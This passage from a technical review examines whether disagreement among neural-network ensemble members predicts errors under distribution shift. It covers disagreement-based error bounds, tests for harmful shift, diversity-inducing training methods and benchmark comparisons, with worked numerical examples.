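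That proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities for every input, and that enough data would identify it. The second assumption fails for an underspecified task such as the stacked images, where no amount of training data can distinguish the digit rule from the vehicle rule. The two papers are therefore compatible. Natural disagreement can be a good measure of uncertainty when more data of the same kind would settle the question, but it can still miss an error that all the members share.

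### Maximal disagreement as a bound on error

The arguments so far treat disagreement as an estimate of error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use it as a worst case instead, so they can push it as high as possible without making it less meaningful. For two classifiers, they define

disagreement discrepancy = disagreement on the new data − disagreement on the familiar data.

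A classifier's error is its disagreement with the true labels. Its error on the new data therefore equals its error on familiar data plus its discrepancy with the true rule. Nobody knows the true rule, but the user can train a second classifier, called the critic, to have as large a discrepancy with the first as possible. The main assumption is that the true rule has no larger a discrepancy than the critic. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

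error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + discrepancy with the critic + √[(n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm)],

where the first two terms on the right come from samples of n familiar and m new inputs. Only the familiar ones need labels.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar images and 33% of new ones. The discrepancy is 30 percentage points. With 10,000 images of each kind and δ = 0.05, the last term adds 2.7 points. The error on new images is then at most 37.7%, if the assumption holds.

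This resembles the argument behind D-BAT, which also bounds a classifier's error by its largest disagreement with a critic, but the two differ in which critics the user allows. A critic with no restrictions could agree with the classifier on every familiar image and contradict it on every new one, which would give a useless bound of 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear critics that use the features the network has already learned. The critic doesn't have to resemble the true rule, as long as its discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's.

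Restricting the critic to the network's features makes the bound useful but can also make it wrong. Suppose the network has learned only the digit in the stacked images, but the correct label depends on the vehicle, and the new images are zeros above trucks and ones above cars. The classifier gets every new image wrong, but the restricted critic has a discrepancy of zero, for the same reason that heads on a shared network can't separate such images. The bound on the error is therefore close to zero.

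Such failures were rare in experiments on a wide range of image benchmarks. Rosenfeld and Garg report that the bound held in effectively every case, including shifts that cut accuracy by as much as 70%, and that the few violations all involved one type of learned representation. Three earlier methods estimated accuracy well on average but usually overestimated it, and the overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell.

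The paper's title rightly calls the bound "almost" provable. Apart from the sampling term, the bound is equivalent to the assumption about the critic, so it is no safer than that assumption, which rests on experiments. As Rosenfeld and Garg stress, no method can bound error on new data without assuming something about that data. Their assumption is at least easy to understand, and a user can sometimes predict when it will fail.

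The bound also depends on how well the critic is trained, because it will be too low if the critic disagrees less than it could. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that earlier losses, including D-BAT's, are poorly suited to maximising disagreement among several classes, and their own loss produced more disagreement. Marchant and colleagues' proofs, mentioned earlier, are a warning that even a purpose-built loss can fall short of the maximum.

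### Maximal disagreement as a test for harmful shift

A user with only a few new inputs may want to know whether to keep using a model. Ginsberg and colleagues designed a test for this in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, whose disagreement loss came up earlier. They call a change in the inputs harmful if it may make the model generalise less well. The user trains classifiers to agree with the model on the training data and disagree with it on the new sample, then repeats the procedure on familiar samples of the same size.

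Classifiers trained this way disagree with the model even on some familiar inputs, so only an unusually high amount of disagreement is evidence that the data have changed. Suppose that in 100 repetitions with 20 familiar inputs, the classifiers disagreed with the model on more than six inputs only five times. If they disagree on 11 of 20 new inputs, the user can conclude that the data have changed, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Ginsberg and colleagues report that their test detected harmful shifts better than existing methods, particularly with small samples.

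For the false-alarm rate to hold, the familiar samples must represent the original data, and the user must train the classifiers the same way each time. The members don't need to be calibrated, and the prior doesn't need to be correct. But the test supports a narrower conclusion, that rules which fit the training data can differ more on the new inputs than on familiar ones.

The model may still be right on all of those inputs. If the task is to recognise digits and only the vehicles have changed, classifiers that learn to use the vehicle could trigger the test even though the model makes no errors. A negative result doesn't show that the model is safe either, because the classifiers may have missed the rule that matters, as a critic can when its features leave out the vehicle.

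## Whether added disagreement predicts errors in experiments

Most experiments on induced disagreement have measured OOD detection, meaning whether members disagree more on new inputs than on familiar ones. A user who already knows that the inputs are new needs to know which predictions on them are wrong. An ensemble can be excellent at OOD detection but useless for predicting errors, as the following six inputs illustrate.

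| Input | Source | Prediction | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar | Right | 0.1 |
| B | Familiar | Right | 0.2 |
| C | New | Right | 0.4 |
| D | New | Wrong | 0.5 |
| E | New | Wrong | 0.6 |
| F | New | Right | 0.7 |

Every new input has more disagreement than every familiar one, so the detection score is a perfect 1. The new inputs form four pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. D and E both have more disagreement than C but less than F, so the wrong prediction has more disagreement in two of the four pairs, which gives a score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

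Pooling the familiar and new inputs would hide this failure. Across all six inputs, the wrong prediction ranks higher in six of eight pairs. This score of 0.75 is fairly good, but only because both errors are on new inputs. A test of error prediction therefore has to compare new inputs with each other.

A test of whether added disagreement predicts errors needs two controls. One is a single network as accurate as the ensemble, since more accurate predictors often give better uncertainty estimates. The other is an ensemble with the same amount of disagreement, randomly reassigned among the new inputs. This second control is needed because some scores improve merely when the ensemble becomes less confident. If a two-class ensemble gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99 on every new input but is right on only 60% of them, its average log loss is 1.85. Lowering those probabilities to 0.6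 cuts the loss to 0.67, although they still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A method has to score better than its shuffled version to show that its disagreement is higher on the inputs it gets wrong.

In *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) defend OOD detection as the better test. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should cover every answer the training data allow, while scores based on the true label check only one. Their example is a network that counts vehicles in camera images. After 17:30, drops of water on the camera hid many cars, and the human annotator counted only the visible ones. A plain ensemble was fairly confident and nearly matched the annotator. Their method, MaxWEnt, spreads a network's weights as widely as the fit to the training data allows, and its predictions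 varied a lot. Scoring against the annotator's count would favour the plain ensemble, even though nobody could have counted the cars accurately.

The example gives good reason to be wary of bad labels. But OOD detection is also flawed, because it penalises an ensemble for being confident on new inputs that it classifies correctly.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compared plain ensembles with two other methods on networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, such as those of airflow around a car. On the car data, all three methods generally gave higher uncertainty to places with larger errors. Across three data sets, however, the methods' relative performance changed with the data and with the criterion used to judge them, which was calibration, error ranking or the response to unfamiliar shapes.

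### Natural disagreement against a larger network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether natural disagreement adds anything that a single network lacks. They trained five copies of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and of three architectures on ImageNet. The copies of an architecture differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. The new data showed the same classes as the training data, but came from other collections or had artificial corruptions such as blur and fog.

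They measured disagreement both as mutual information and as variance, summed over the classes. With variance, the ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

uncertainty of the average prediction = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members,

where the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 − Σ p², summed over the class probabilities p. Two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) each have an uncertainty of 0.18. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an uncertainty of 0.5, and the variance makes up the difference of 0.32.

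The variance was higher on the new data, as earlier studies had found. But new data also contain more inputs for which each network's own prediction is uncertain. When the researchers compared familiar and new inputs with the same average uncertainty across the individual networks, the variance was nearly identical. The remaining differences were a few per cent at most or not statistically significant.

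A small example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the variance is 0.02 where the members are individually confident and 0.10 where they are unsure, on both familiar and new data. If the members are unsure on 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of new ones, the average variance is 0.028 on the familiar data and 0.06 on the new data. The average more than doubles, but in this example the variance adds no information beyond the members' individual confidence.

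The variance on an image equals the improvement in Brier score that averaging brings over a typical member, by a version of the identity for squared error. Abe and colleagues then compared this improvement, image by image, with the improvement from replacing one ResNet-18 with a wider network that performed about as well overall as an ensemble of four ResNet-18s. The two improvements were strongly correlated on both familiar and new images. Members disagreed mostly on images where a larger network would do better, which fits the theory Dern and colleagues later derived for random-feature models.

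The ensembles were not unusually robust either. Their accuracy and calibration on new data were related to their performance on familiar data in the same way as for single networks. This was also true of ensembles that mixed architectures.

These comparisons were between whole data sets, so variance could still separate right from wrong predictions within the new data. They also don't cover induced disagreement, which could easily break the pattern. For example, a D-BAT pair that gives confident, opposite answers on new images has high variance and low average uncertainty on those images. Disagreement would then be a more distinctive signal of new data, but it could still be unrelated to the ensemble's errors.

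When the task is only to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, disagreement can be worse than a single network's confidence. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied networks trained on ImageNet. At a threshold with a 95% true-positive rate, mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, had a 30 to 40% worse false-positive rate on some OOD data sets than the entropy of one network's prediction. Ensembles still detected OOD images better than single networks. Xia and Bouganis suggest that this is because each member is a detector, and averaging several different detectors gives a better one. Averaging a detection score made for single networks across the members worked better still. Good OOD detection by an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that its disagreement is informative.

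### Rewarding disagreement on the training inputs

In a second study, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues deliberately varied the amount of disagreement in nearly 600 classification ensembles. Three of their four training procedures add a measure of disagreement to the loss, with an adjustable weight that lets the term either encourage or discourage disagreement. The measures included mutual information and the variance of the probabilities that members give to the true class.

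Encouraging disagreement improved ensembles of small networks such as ResNet-8 but consistently harmed ensembles of larger ones such as ResNet-18. Discouraging disagreement did little harm to the ensembles of larger networks and sometimes improved them.

Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to confident, correct predictions, which make up most of a large network's output. If two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, neither can go much higher, so they can differ only if one goes lower. Lowering one to 0.79 raises the members' average log loss by 0.113, and averaging the two predictions recovers only 0.006 of that. The harm disappears where the members are undecided. If both give the correct class a probability of 0.5, moving them to 0.7 and 0.3 leaves their average, and therefore the ensemble's loss, unchanged.

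The researchers also looked at disagreement that doesn't make the individual members worse. They assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 independently trained networks, and some of these ensembles mixed architectures. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but using more powerful networks helped far more, even though such networks often disagreed much less.

The added terms compared members on labelled training inputs, so these results apply most directly to negative correlation learning, MOD-in and SED, which also reward disagreement on those inputs. Function-space repulsion on the training images probably faces the same trade-off. Abe and colleagues left out methods that compare weights, features or gradients. Anchoring also works differently, since it never rewards members for differing.

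D-BAT, DivDis and MOD encourage disagreement on inputs outside the training data. They can harm confident, correct predictions there only if the unlabelled collection contains familiar images or new ones that the members already get right. In reviewing earlier work, Abe and colleagues list D-BAT and MOD among methods with no consistently demonstrated benefit, except for small networks or when additional training data are available. They judged their own ensembles by how well they predicted, which leaves open whether the extra disagreement occurred where the ensembles made errors.

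The trade-off may depend on what a method compares between members. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) penalises members for having similar saliency maps, which highlight the image regions that influence a prediction. It reports that this penalty produced moderate disagreement and harmed individual members less than other diversity methods did.

A disagreement term can also have almost no visible effect on a large data set. Rubinstein and colleagues counted how many different labels the five members of an ensemble gave to each mildly corrupted ImageNet photograph. The average was 1.04 with either the D-BAT or the DivDis loss, lower than the 1.11 from varying the training settings alone. If such an ensemble fails to predict errors, that is little evidence about whether induced disagreement predicts them, because the training induced hardly any.

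### Agreement across many models

Natural disagreement has been better at estimating a model's overall accuracy on new data. When many networks' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when they do, agreement between pairs of networks also tends to follow a line, with largely the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can find the line from unlabelled data and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data.

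In a simplified case, the agreement of many pairs might follow

agreement on new data = 1.2 × agreement on familiar data − 0.30.

A network that is 95% accurate on familiar data should then be about 84% accurate on the new data. The user can also check whether the pairs lie on a line before trusting the estimate. This method relies on a weaker assumption than the result of Jiang and colleagues, because agreement doesn't have to equal accuracy as long as both follow the same line.

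The estimates were more accurate than those of existing methods across a wide range of networks and OOD benchmarks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't claim the pattern is universal, and the match between the two lines seems to be specific to neural networks. The paper is the best evidence that disagreement can track errors on unfamiliar data, but it concerns error rates rather than individual predictions.

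It also concerns natural disagreement. Suppose a D-BAT pair agrees on 95% of familiar images but, because of its penalty, on only 10% of new ones. The pair would lie far below the line for ordinary pairs whatever the true labels were, and a line fitted to D-BAT pairs would reflect the strength of the penalty.

### Rejecting the least certain predictions

The usual test of error ranking is selective prediction, in which the model declines to answer on the inputs it is least certain about and the user measures its accuracy on the rest. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared ways of closing the gap between a real classifier and one that ranks its errors perfectly. On CIFAR-100, plain ensembles improved the ranking. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number, made the stated confidence more accurate but did not help close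 the gap. This is expected, because it raises or lowers the confidence of every prediction while largely preserving their order.

The gap widened as the data moved further from the training set, both in artificial examples and on Camelyon17's tissue images from a new hospital. Classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence on this data, so error ranking gets harder on the inputs that induced disagreement is meant for.

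Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) provide a rare comparison of an induced method with a plain ensemble in *probly*, a software library with a benchmark. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The selective score is the average accuracy as the share of rejected images rises from zero towards 100%. The detection scores are the chance that an OOD image has a higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

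| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Ten heads on one network | 0.994 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| DARE | 0.994 | 0.879 | 0.914 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Same plain ensemble, range measure | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Biased starts, range measure | 0.996 | 0.917 | 0.951 |

DARE, which makes the members' weights as large as the fit allows, did worse than the plain ensemble on all three tests. It needed ten networks to do about as well as a single network. These results conflict with the original experiments by de Mathelin and colleagues, who report that DARE gives significantly better uncertainty estimates outside the training domain than recent deep ensembles.

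Tuning may explain part of the conflict. Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, but a DARE threshold that suits one network and data set may not suit another. Their result is a fair guide to what a user would get from published settings, but other settings might work better.

The last two rows make a cleaner comparison because both use the range measure, which takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class and calculates how much the entropy could vary within those limits. The first of these rows applies the measure to the plain ensemble, which requires no further training. The second, credal relative likelihood, starts its members with strong biases towards different classes. These biases made practically no difference to the scores.

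On ImageNet, the biased members scored 0.806 at near detection, compared with 0.783 for the plain ensemble under its usual measure, mutual information. The plain ensemble scored 0.800 under the range measure, so most of the gain came from the measure rather than from induced disagreement. At far detection, the plain ensemble scored slightly higher than the biased members, 0.828 to 0.827. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that any method that produces a set of predictions can use any measure computed from such a set, so a comparison that changes both the method and the measure can't show which one mattered.

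The selective scores are less informative than they look because they come from familiar test images and have little room to vary. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, a perfect ranking would score 0.999 and a random one 0.95. Hofman and colleagues also ranked the images by total uncertainty, which includes each member's own uncertainty, so ten heads on one network could score 0.994 at selective prediction even though their disagreement was useless for detection. The table therefore does not show how well disagreement alone ranks errors on new data.

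Training a ten-member ensemble took about 5 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 minutes for a single network, and about 25 hours on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours.

Hofman and colleagues did use a random control in their experiments on active learning, in which a model chooses the inputs that people should label next. On CIFAR-10, ensembles that chose their own inputs clearly beat a single network that chose the images on which its two most likely classes were closest in probability. But ensembles that chose at random already matched that network, so the advantage came mainly from ensembles being better predictors. On two tabular data sets, most methods did no better than a single network that chose at random, and choosing inputs by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. This evidence is indirect, because an input can be useful for training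 even if the model predicts it correctly, but it offers little support for the value of disagreement itself.

### The missing comparisons

No published benchmark appears to compare anchored, repulsive, anti-regularized and plain ensembles under one protocol, even for OOD detection. Hofman and colleagues list the methods available in *probly* and in three similar libraries. Only *probly* has DARE, and the ImageNet results don't include it. None of the four is listed as having anchored ensembles, repulsive ensembles, randomized prior functions, D-BAT or DivDis. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey covers anchored ensembles and repulsive heads, but its comparison tables use qualitative ratings.

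De Mathelin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of a method that deliberately widens disagreement, testing MaxWEnt against more than thirty competitors. It ranked in the top three in every configuration. However, the benchmark measured OOD detection rather than error prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that spreading the weights so widely usually lowers performance on familiar data.

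Scientists are already using these methods. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, describes a repulsive ensemble for separating real astronomical detections from false ones.

There is even less evidence on whether added disagreement predicts errors. Pearce and colleagues' test on held-out clothing classes can't show this, because every available label was wrong and there were no correct predictions to compare with the errors. Diaz-Bone and colleagues achieved a better correlation between spread and error for reward estimates in a cart-and-pole task. Measuring the amount of disagreement can't replace testing whether it predicts errors, since Benoit and colleagues proved that ensemble members can differ widely without any of them doing better than chance.

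Researchers could test whether added disagreement predicts errors using Camelyon17, which provides true labels for images from a new hospital and has already been used to train several of the methods. They could rank the new hospital's images by each ensemble's disagreement, count the errors near the top, and compare the result with rankings by a single network's confidence and by shuffled disagreement scores.

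Choosing the settings fairly is harder. De Mathelin and colleagues argue that tuning on familiar data favours ensembles with too little spread, because most of the uncertainty there comes from noise. Tuning on labels from the test hospital would give every method information that its users wouldn't have. A benchmark could instead tune the methods on one unfamiliar hospital and test them on another, allowing each method the same number of tuning trials.
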